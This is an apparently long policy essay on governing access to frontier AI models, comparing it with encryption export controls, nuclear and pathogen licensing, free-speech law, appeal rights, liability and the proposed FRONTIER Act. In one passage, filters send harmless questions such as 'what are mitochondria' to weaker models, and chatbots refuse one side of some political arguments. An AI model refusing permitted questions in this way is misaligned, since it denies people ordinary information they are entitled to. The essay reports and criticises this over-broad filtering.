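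In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers. Less than two years later Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export list and begun allowing exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

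Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. A free Australian program called Fortify restored full 128-bit protection to the export version of Netscape's browser. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals because of the rules, and court cases over encryption code added to the pressure to relax them. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Publicly available source code needed only a notification.

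The 40-bit limit probably kept a great deal of foreign traffic readable for years, because most people use whatever protection comes with their browser. But the people with the most to hide had the strongest reason to install something better. A gate against AI misuse is aimed at people like them, so slowing down everyone else is much less useful.

A frontier model is harder to replace than an encryption program. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while only a handful of companies can train a model close to the frontier. A gate on AI can therefore work for some time, but if even one of these companies publishes its model's weights, people anywhere in the world can get a substitute.

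### Time to repair

The best argument for a gate is that it delays attackers, even though it won't keep them out forever. AI Frontiers, which opposes using nuclear controls as a model for AI, agrees that export controls give the controlling country "a window of time before competitors catch up". If defenders use that window to repair software, attackers who get a similar model six months later will find fewer flaws to exploit.

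A six-month delay would be nearly useless for plutonium, but it can help with software flaws because a flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix. The case for delay is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch the human body and a new vaccine usually takes much longer than six months to develop and distribute.

The main test is Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced for Anthropic that comparable models "have now arrived", since GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. The head start had lasted a little under six months.

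Some large companies used the head start well. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This is the best evidence that the head start helped, although it comes from Anthropic and its partners, and the number of patches doesn't show how many attacks they prevented.

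Repairs to open-source software were much slower. Openwall (2026), a security project, quoted the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic updated them in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

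Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for every one that maintainers fixed in this period. Maintainers released about three fixes a day, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The comparison is slightly rough because *About this dashboard* explains that Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings in November.

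The queue was even longer before the reporting stage. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376, of which about 94% were real. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". It had also not yet reported many of the flaws that reviewers had confirmed.

Critics have used these figures to question the whole project. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That percentage understates how often maintainers fixed the flaws they knew about, because most of the findings were candidates that no maintainer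 had heard about. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws they knew about. VulnCheck counted ledger entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's higher figure includes every fix it knows a maintainer has released.

Anthropic has since answered part of Schneier's complaint. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it didn't change the details. Raw counts can also understate the benefit. The published advisories cover flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, and in the Linux kernel. A single fix to either can protect millions of machines.

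But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw in everyone else's copy. Open-source developers often publish a code change before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such changes to the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. As open models improve and get cheaper, developers will have to deliver updates much sooner after publishing a fix.

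Glasswing is therefore evidence for a temporary gate mainly for companies that have their own security staff and can push updates to their customers. For open-source software, a longer gate would have helped little. At the recent pace, another month would have added about 100 fixes, while nearly 4,500 reported flaws were still waiting. Paying more people to review and repair the code would probably have done more good.

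## Whether AI is different because people think with it

Vetting that delays attackers by a few months also delays everyone else, and most people want a frontier model for something other than hacking. Controls on plutonium and anthrax affect almost no one's daily life because few people ever handle either, but a rule on who may use AI affects people while they read, write and make up their minds.

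Some critics of restricted access conclude that governments and companies shouldn't treat AI like the older dual-use technologies. Their argument has four steps:

1. People use AI to read, write, reason and decide.
2. A rule on access to AI is therefore partly a rule on how people may think.
3. Such a rule reaches the whole public, whereas rules on plutonium and anthrax reach a few specialists.
4. Restricting AI therefore needs a much stronger justification than restricting dangerous materials.

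There is good evidence for the first step. In 2025, economists working with OpenAI sorted a large sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic for the paper *How People Use ChatGPT*. By July of that year, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, and only about 4% of messages concerned programming. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. These figures cover one product and are over a year old, so the total number of AI users is probably higher now. But they include every ChatGPT model, and someone who wants help wording a letter rarely needs the best one.

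### Three complaints in one

The fullest case against licensed access is *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, published in July 2026 by SpeechMap, a project that tests which subjects AI models refuse to discuss. Licensing printing presses was censorship even though people could still say what they liked in the town square, because a press was the only way to reach a large audience. SpeechMap argues that AI is becoming as important for composing text as the press was for distributing it, so a model that won't help with a topic makes writing about it harder without forbidding it.

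The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued in June 2026 that freedom of expression "requires access to these tools", though it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules. The campaign site Right to Compute sums up the idea this way: "Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech."

These critics combine three complaints that support different conclusions. The breadth complaint is that one tool now serves nearly every purpose, so losing it does far more harm than losing a specialised one. Manila Bulletin's *Make access to AI a human right* (2025) argues that withholding such a general technology "isn't neutral", because it determines who can participate fully in education, work and public life. The intimacy complaint is that requests to an AI reveal what a person is thinking. The dependence complaint is that taking a model away damages work, or even thinking,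 that someone has already built around it.

### Requests that reveal thoughts

Someone who asks a chatbot how to tell their family they have lost their faith has told the company that runs it something they may not have told anyone else.

Freedom of thought is a recognised human right, and an unusually strong one. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, explains that states can't suspend it even in a national emergency. International law doesn't define "thought", but in 2021 the UN expert Ahmed Shaheed proposed that the right has four parts:

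- people don't have to reveal their thoughts
- nobody may punish them for their thoughts, whether real or inferred
- nobody may alter their thoughts by improper means
- states must create conditions in which people can think freely

The first part fits the intimacy version well. But the absolute protection covers only what goes on inside a person's head. States may limit the outward expression of thought by law, for example to protect public safety. A request to an AI is hard to classify because the user has put a thought into words and sent it to a company, but often to work out what they think. ODIHR raises the same difficulty when it asks which intrusions require absolute protection and which ones the ordinary right to privacy can deal with. Scholars have proposed one test based on how serious the intrusion is and another based on how vulnerable the person is.

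Ordinary privacy suits most requests better than the protection given to inner thought. If every prompt counted as inner thought, a company could never check one for a plan to spread a disease.

The intimacy version is also an objection to monitoring people rather than to refusing them access. A company can record the requests of users it has never vetted, so giving everyone the unrestricted model would not make their requests more private. Vetting does make the exposure worse in one respect, because it links everything a user asks to a passport or company registration. The remedies are to keep records for less time and give customers control of them.

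Protecting freedom of thought doesn't always mean widening access either. Writers on cognitive liberty, the idea that people should control their own minds, often see AI itself as the danger. Tech Policy Press' *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* describes companies building "a system of cognitive capture" that influences what people notice, prefer and feel. Jacob Mchangama, a free-speech scholar, told Big Think that AI may affect "even our freedom of thought" because people increasingly get their information through it. His team tested popular models with 268 prompts and often found inconsistent standards. If these writers are right, giving more people access to a few companies' models could leave them less free to think for themselves.

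### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind, which would make losing an AI model something like an injury. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining it turning takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape for them, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the button does the same job, so it shouldn't matter that it is outside the skull. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

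Clark and Chalmers then apply the principle to beliefs. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, so the notebook is part of his mind. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

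*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what this would mean for a legal right to mental integrity. Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he wrote that building "hybrid thinking systems" is part of human nature.

One objection to counting outside tools as part of a person's mind is that they are "too easily decoupled" from the person. Clark and Chalmers reply that the brain also loses abilities temporarily during sleep or drunkenness, and that a tool counts if it is generally there when needed. An AI model on a company's servers does badly on this test because the company can switch it off in an evening. Oddly, a company could weaken its users' claim that the model is part of their minds by making the service less reliable.

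Otto also trusts his notebook automatically, and it contains only what he once accepted and wrote down, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this second feature is necessary. An AI's answer usually lacks both features, since a Fable user has never seen it before and would be unwise to trust it automatically. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) puts generative AI in its own category, between creation that a person directs from within and the extended mind. An account that holds years of someone's notes and decisions is much more like the notebook, but protecting it mainly means letting the user keep those records.

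The main rival view is embedded cognition. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, its supporters deny that any part of a person's surroundings is literally part of their mind. On this view, the notebook helps Otto remember but isn't his memory. Critics also argue that the parity principle assumes what it is meant to prove, since someone who thinks the mind stops at the skull has no reason to accept it.

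Policymakers don't need to settle this dispute. A law firm that has built its document review around a model needs time to replace it, whether or not the model counts as part of its lawyers' minds. The sensible protection is notice before withdrawal, which US agencies normally give licence holders. But the dependence version of the argument doesn't apply to someone who has never had the model. A researcher who is refused access to Mythos 5.2 by Anthropic doesn't lose anything they already relied on.

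Even the June suspension is a weak example, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, hardly long enough to become part of how anyone thinks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### Secret knowledge about bombs

The Spectator Australia's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026) took the June directive as a sign that Washington now puts frontier models in the same category as weapons. US nuclear law controls knowledge as well as material, which complicates the usual objection to that comparison, that nobody thinks with plutonium. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if they work alone from public sources. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Other information becomes an official secret only when the government classifies it.

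Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

The rule's main test in court came in 1979. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department staff for an article in *The Progressive* magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government accepted that the science was already public, but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together. A federal judge stopped publication.

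This was a prior restraint: the government prevented speech instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts rarely allow prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* after another newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, so no higher court ruled on the born-secret rule.

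The case is relevant to AI because models are good at combining scattered public facts. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb could well break the Atomic Energy Act, even if it had learned only from public texts. With a closed model, only the answers might be secret, because the company can filter them. An open-weight model might itself be born secret, because its answers are extremely difficult to filter.

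Nuclear law therefore weakens the claim that AI is the first technology where control reaches what people may think and say. It is still a limited precedent, because it covers one narrow subject and rests on a ruling that no appeal court reviewed. Controls on uranium and plutonium also back up the restrictions on nuclear knowledge, since someone who has a bomb design still can't build the bomb without the material. A software exploit needs no controlled material, so if controls on the knowledge fail, there is no second control to stop someone from using it.

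### Encryption code as speech

In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, courts considered whether software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project, but the State Department required an export licence. In 1996 a district court ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, but it didn't extend that protection to object code, the version that a computer runs. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could settle the question, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

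Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In his case, a different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

This reasoning gives a model's weights little protection, because people don't learn ideas by reading the numbers in them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare weights to object code and think the First Amendment probably doesn't cover them. They expect it to cover the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, as well as text that people produce with a model, which they see as an amplified form of the user's own speech. The First Amendment also protects readers, and the Supreme Court has upheld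 Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda.

### Model access as a prior restraint

Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI but think the government would have to justify several of them as limits on speech. Requiring a licence to offer a model over an API or to publish its weights would be an administrative prior restraint, like requiring a permit for a street march. The table sets out their analysis, which assumes that the First Amendment applies to AI at all.

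| What the government does | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| Bans the publication of AI research | Publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage |
| Requires a licence to release a model or offer access to it | Clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusals |
| Requires safety tests that don't single out any subject | A substantial connection to an important public interest |
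| Requires filters on a subject, such as biological weapons | A compelling public interest, and a rule no broader than it needs to be |

The last row matters most for models like Fable 5. Mark and Scher think that a required filter on biological weapons could survive in court. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution, and didn't require proof that an attack was imminent. But the filter would have to be narrow. When Fable 5 launched, The Verge and NBC News found that it sent questions such as "what are mitochondria" to a weaker model, according to SpeechMap. A law that required such a broad filter would be hard to defend in court.

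No law required it. The First Amendment limits the government, so a company may refuse to discuss mitochondria. But it is hard to tell which refusals are the company's own choice. The Commerce Secretary said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 before it came back, and SpeechMap argues that Anthropic can no longer freely loosen its cybersecurity filters. That may be true of cybersecurity, but Anthropic sharply narrowed its biology filter in August, so it could still loosen at least some restrictions after the government's review.

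The directive itself was a binding government order, which makes it easier to challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a foreign user's question "releases" a model, because the user never sees its weights or code. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and US sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Both exemptions protect free access to information. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that the exemption for informational materials covers Fable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

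### State right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators want to protect access to computing directly by statute, and in April 2025 Montana became the first state to do so. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test in the table above. The Right to Compute campaign appeals to freedom of thought, but the Act relies on the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution.

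The Act would make it hard for Montana to require a licence for running an open-weight model at home. *Right to Compute Explained*, by Barkley and Chinault, gives a similar example of a family that needs special approval for a powerful home server. But the Act binds only state and local government, not the federal government, so it could not have stopped the June directive. It also gives customers no claim against Anthropic if the company refuses them access to Mythos, so it does more to protect the use of substitutes for restricted models than to widen access to the models themselves.

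Other states have moved slowly. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill, but its Senate status in May was "interim study", according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists five such measures in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, some with identical wording. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that these laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI while large companies are racing to build data centres.

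### What people lose at the gate

The breadth version of the argument depends on how much people lose, and most Fable users lose very little. Anthropic restricts a few fields, and its classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. When SpeechMap ran its own questions on Fable 5 after the model returned in July, only a small fraction of the answers had changed.

A blocked question also usually goes to a weaker model, which may well answer it, whereas an unlicensed author under press licensing could not legally print the book at all. SpeechMap's comparison with a tax is therefore more accurate than its comparison with the press. The burden is usually small, because the weaker model was near the frontier a few months earlier, but it is much greater for a virologist, all of whose work is in a restricted field.

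Defenders of the gates can also cite the filters in libraries and schools. A US law passed in 2000 requires public libraries that take certain federal funds to filter obscene images on their computers, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2003. But some of the justices relied on an adult being able to ask a librarian to turn the filter off. Someone who wants Anthropic to loosen its cybersecurity filters has to prove their identity, describe their work and wait for a decision. The library case therefore supports only a filter that adults can get past much more easily than Anthropic's. Schools are an even weaker precedent, because they filter on behalf of children in their care.

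The better answer to these defences is that the restricted fields overlap with ordinary study. A student learning how viruses enter cells, a patient reading about gene therapy and a programmer fixing a memory fault all come close to a restricted subject without wanting to harm anyone. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* argues that refusals affect how people think as well as what they can say, because people often use chatbots to look for perspectives they haven't considered. In its examples, which are political, chatbots readily argued for one side on transgender rights and European colonialism but refused to argue for the other.

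The restrictions could also spread. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) described OpenAI's limits on its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, as part of a broader trend, and Anthropic has since restricted help with building frontier language models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found in July that models' answers reproduced repressive governments' limits on political speech for users in other countries. The finding is a warning about what filtering can become, but it does not concern vetting, and no company asks users for a credential before discussing politics.

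Companies have restricted more fields, but Anthropic's narrower biology filter shows that a restricted field can shrink as the classifier improves. The breadth version of the argument is therefore a good reason to keep filters narrow, but it is a weak case against having them at all.

The breadth version of the argument is much stronger against restricting access to a whole model. During the June suspension, nobody could use Fable 5 even to write a wedding speech. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, everyone else lost its harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Whoever closes off a whole model should therefore have to show that blocking the dangerous fields alone would not work. Plutonium regulators don't face this demand, because ordinary people don't need plutonium. Anthropic's current pause on the general release of new models can meet that demand only as long as its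 classifiers can't separate dangerous requests from the rest.

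## Who decides, by what rules, and with what appeal

A company can go to court to challenge the US government's refusal to license it for radioactive material, but if Anthropic refuses it access to Mythos 5.2, its main recourse is to apply again with better evidence.

### How the government refuses a nuclear or pathogen licence

The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC its power to license and limits that power. Staff who intend to refuse an application must tell the applicant in writing what is wrong with it. The applicant normally has 20 days to demand a hearing before an administrative judge or a licensing board. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the result and then go to a federal court of appeals. Because the criteria are public, the applicant can argue that it met them.

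If the NRC suspends a licence without warning, the holder can immediately ask the judge to lift the suspension, arguing that it rests on suspicion or error rather than "adequate evidence".

Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens have more limited appeal rights. The government can refuse or withdraw a registration if the laboratory breaks the rules, or if the health secretary decides that public safety requires it. The laboratory has 30 days to appeal in writing, and a scientist who fails the FBI check has 180 days. The department that made the decision also decides the appeal, and those appealing have no right to call witnesses, though a court can review the outcome.

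The 2002 law behind the pathogen rules also lets the department and the court consider evidence that the applicant never sees, if disclosing it could endanger national security or a criminal investigation. But a judge who thinks the applicant should be able to respond can have the government provide an edited copy or an unclassified summary.

Export controls give exporters much less protection. The Commerce Department normally tells exporters why it intends to refuse a licence and gives them 20 days to reply. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. An exporter can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but a court won't ordinarily consider whether the decision was reasonable. The export controls that officials used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June therefore belong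 to one of the older regimes in which courts have the least say.

### What a refused AI user can do

A customer who lost trusted access would struggle to sue Anthropic or OpenAI for breach of contract, because both companies reserve the right to end that access at their sole discretion. US law bars companies from refusing customers because of race, but otherwise leaves them largely free to choose their customers. Competition law rarely forces a company to supply a rival.

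European data protection law may help a little more. If a fully automated process refuses someone access and the refusal significantly affects them, they can ask for a human to review the decision. A freelance security tester who lost work might qualify, but a hobbyist probably wouldn't. The right belongs to individuals, so a company can't use it.

RUSI asks who sets the tiers in any tiered scheme, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Anthropic does fairly well on criteria, since applicants can read what evidence each tier requires, but badly on recourse, because it makes the rules, applies them and hears any complaints itself.

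An organisation left off the government's trusted partner list is worse off still, because there is no public application process and it may never receive a refusal it could challenge. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the executive order doesn't define "trusted partner". The law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to engage "proactively" with the agencies. That is sensible advice for a client, but it also means a company with good lobbyists has a better chance of being listed than one without.

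The excluded organisation could sue, but it would first have to persuade a court that the government had made a final decision about it. That is difficult when officials and developers choose partners together under a scheme described as voluntary. The organisation's other option is to seek political support. Several senators have written to the administration asking for details of the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

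### How much can reasonably stay secret

Officials have a good case for keeping some discretion, because rules are slow. Smith argued in 2024 that speed may be the most important quality in a body that licenses AI.

The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), inadvertently supports that argument. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous, and any change would take at least 180 days to take effect. At its recent pace, Anthropic could release two more versions of Mythos in that time.

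Another argument for keeping a threshold secret is that developers can build models that fall just below a published one, much as Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay under US export-control limits.

This justifies hiding the NSA's test questions, but it is a poor reason to hide the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An attacker gains little from learning that grid operators qualify. Public criteria do help dishonest applicants prepare, as GAO's undercover tests showed, but visiting applicants' premises is a better safeguard than keeping the criteria secret.

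The pathogen law already provides a workable way to handle material that must stay classified. A judge could see the NSA's full results while the developer got a summary it could respond to. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centre-left think tank Third Way, similarly recommends consulting intelligence agencies but making the evaluations as transparent as practicable. It also says that a decision to block a model should be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

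The administration is publicly known to have intervened against releases twice, with the June directive and with the request to OpenAI two weeks later. Critics sometimes overstate how much is happening in secret. ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The criteria are unspecified, but two known interventions are not enough to show a regular practice.

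### Favouritism and retaliation

An official who doesn't have to give reasons can help friends and punish enemies without anyone being able to prove it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. It also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release.

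Large developers may mind this arrangement less than expected. Just Security argues that companies confident of their access to the White House can gain more by influencing its discretion than they would from a comprehensive law. RUSI sees a risk for the same companies, because a developer that negotiates alone is easier to pressure, especially if the government has just designated it a supply chain risk. An agreed industry standard would give it firmer grounds for refusing.

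There is no public evidence that officials have favoured a trusted partner or shut one out for political reasons. The administration restored Anthropic's models in under three weeks despite its dispute with the company, which suggests it was not trying to destroy it. But the government never published its reasons for the directive, so outsiders can't rule out retaliation. Publishing written reasons would protect honest officials as well as developers.

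In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars officials from pressuring private companies into punishing someone for their views. An organisation that lost early access because of its politics could rely on that ruling, but it would first need to find out why it lost access.

Most reformers want to move the decision out of the White House and tie it to published rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says penalties must not depend on "political whims". The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

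Moving the decision to another part of the government would help less than it seems. Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the testing centre CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is still part of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. Lutnick sent the June letter to Anthropic. Even an independent commission isn't safe from the president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. A right to go to court is therefore better protection than an agency that is independent on paper.

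### Companies that judge their customers and rivals

A security firm that scans software for flaws may need Mythos to keep up, and has to ask Anthropic for access. Since August, Anthropic has also been selling code scans by Mythos 5, in competition with such firms. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has turned down a firm for competing with it, but a competitor that it did turn down would have good reason to wonder whether that was why.

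The companies can reply that nobody else knows their models as well, and that they suffer if they choose badly. A customer refused by Anthropic can also try OpenAI. These are fair points about ordinary mistakes, but they are weaker when the refused firm is a competitor, because the company may gain from wrongly refusing it.

One proposed remedy is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body whose rules bind a whole industry under government supervision. US stockbrokers already have one, FINRA. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering such a body for AI. A developer found to have broken the body's rules could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

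Industry funding is the obvious weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to prevent such conflicts of interest by having more public than industry governors, but public governors can develop conflicts too.

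In September, developers signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

A self-regulatory body would also do little for the security firm, because only developers could appeal to it. The firm needs someone outside Anthropic to review its application. Meta already has an outside Oversight Board that can overturn some of its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board hears only a tiny share of the cases people send it, but Anthropic and OpenAI presumably refuse far fewer security firms than Meta removes posts. They could afford a small panel of outside security experts, which would be worth trying before Congress passes a law.

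### When a vetted user does harm

Suppose a penetration tester with Red Team Access uses Mythos to break into a hospital's systems without permission. The tester has committed a crime and the hospital can sue, but the tester may have no money, so the hospital will then consider suing Anthropic.

A plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic was careless and could have foreseen the harm. Courts are often reluctant to blame a supplier for a customer's deliberate crime. They make an exception for negligent entrustment, which means handing over a dangerous thing despite good reason to expect misuse, such as lending a car to a drunk driver.

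In a lawsuit, a record of thorough vetting could help Anthropic as evidence that it took reasonable care. The same record could help the plaintiff, because it proves that Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for ordinary customers and may contain a warning sign that a reviewer missed.

OpenAI's contract makes the customer cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a claim, but this doesn't stop the hospital from suing OpenAI. Even if the government had helped choose the user as a trusted partner, the hospital would probably get nothing from the government, because US law generally protects federal agencies from being sued over policy judgements.

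There may be another gap in defence work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes treating AI like nuclear materials and pathogens, argues that legal protections written for makers of military equipment can also shield AI companies, even for risks the companies should have anticipated.

Nuclear law is much clearer about who pays for an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large US reactor must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The cover applies whichever company was at fault, so victims don't have to establish fault before claiming. In return, the Act caps what the industry has to pay.

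*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for AI companies that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Because the companies' own money would be at stake, a developer could have a strong reason to complain about a rival's lax vetting. But insurance pays only when the insured company is liable, so Congress or the courts would still have to decide when a developer is liable for harm its users cause.

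The main proposals don't settle that either. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes blanket protection from liability, but Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title, finds it unclear what liability would back the scheme.

The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verifiers, private organisations that assess whether the largest developers manage catastrophic risks properly, and would give them strong protection from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be immune. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work. The main threat to a careless verifier would be losing its licence. The regulator would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the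 verifier had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

### The European Union's powers

The EU already has a published system for examining and restricting frontier models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, and Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

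A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Before the Commission restricts a model, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

RUSI describes the contrast between these powers and the classified US threshold as arguably "the heart of the matter". But published powers can be vague. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is their regulator. The EU's powers may soon face a serious test, as Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

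### The FRONTIER Act

Several writers, including the legal research group LawAI, see the June directive as a reason for the US to pass a statute too. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government used a blunt measure because it had no standard way to assess a model and no proportionate remedy.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, responded in July with the FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk that the model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The procedure has two stages:

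1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent. It can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary must decide within another 30. At the hearing the department has to show the developer everything it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order, the same phrase that the NRC uses.
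2. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days at a time. The department must publish it, with redactions where necessary, and the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

This is far better than a letter without detailed reasons, but no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks. Under the bill, officials could issue another order that short, let it lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. Letting the court review provisional orders quickly would fix this, and the orders could stay in force during the review.

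The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. This is the strongest protection against retaliation in any of the US proposals, but it depends on why the government acted. Officials could cite a lesser threat to national security and say the rule didn't apply, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

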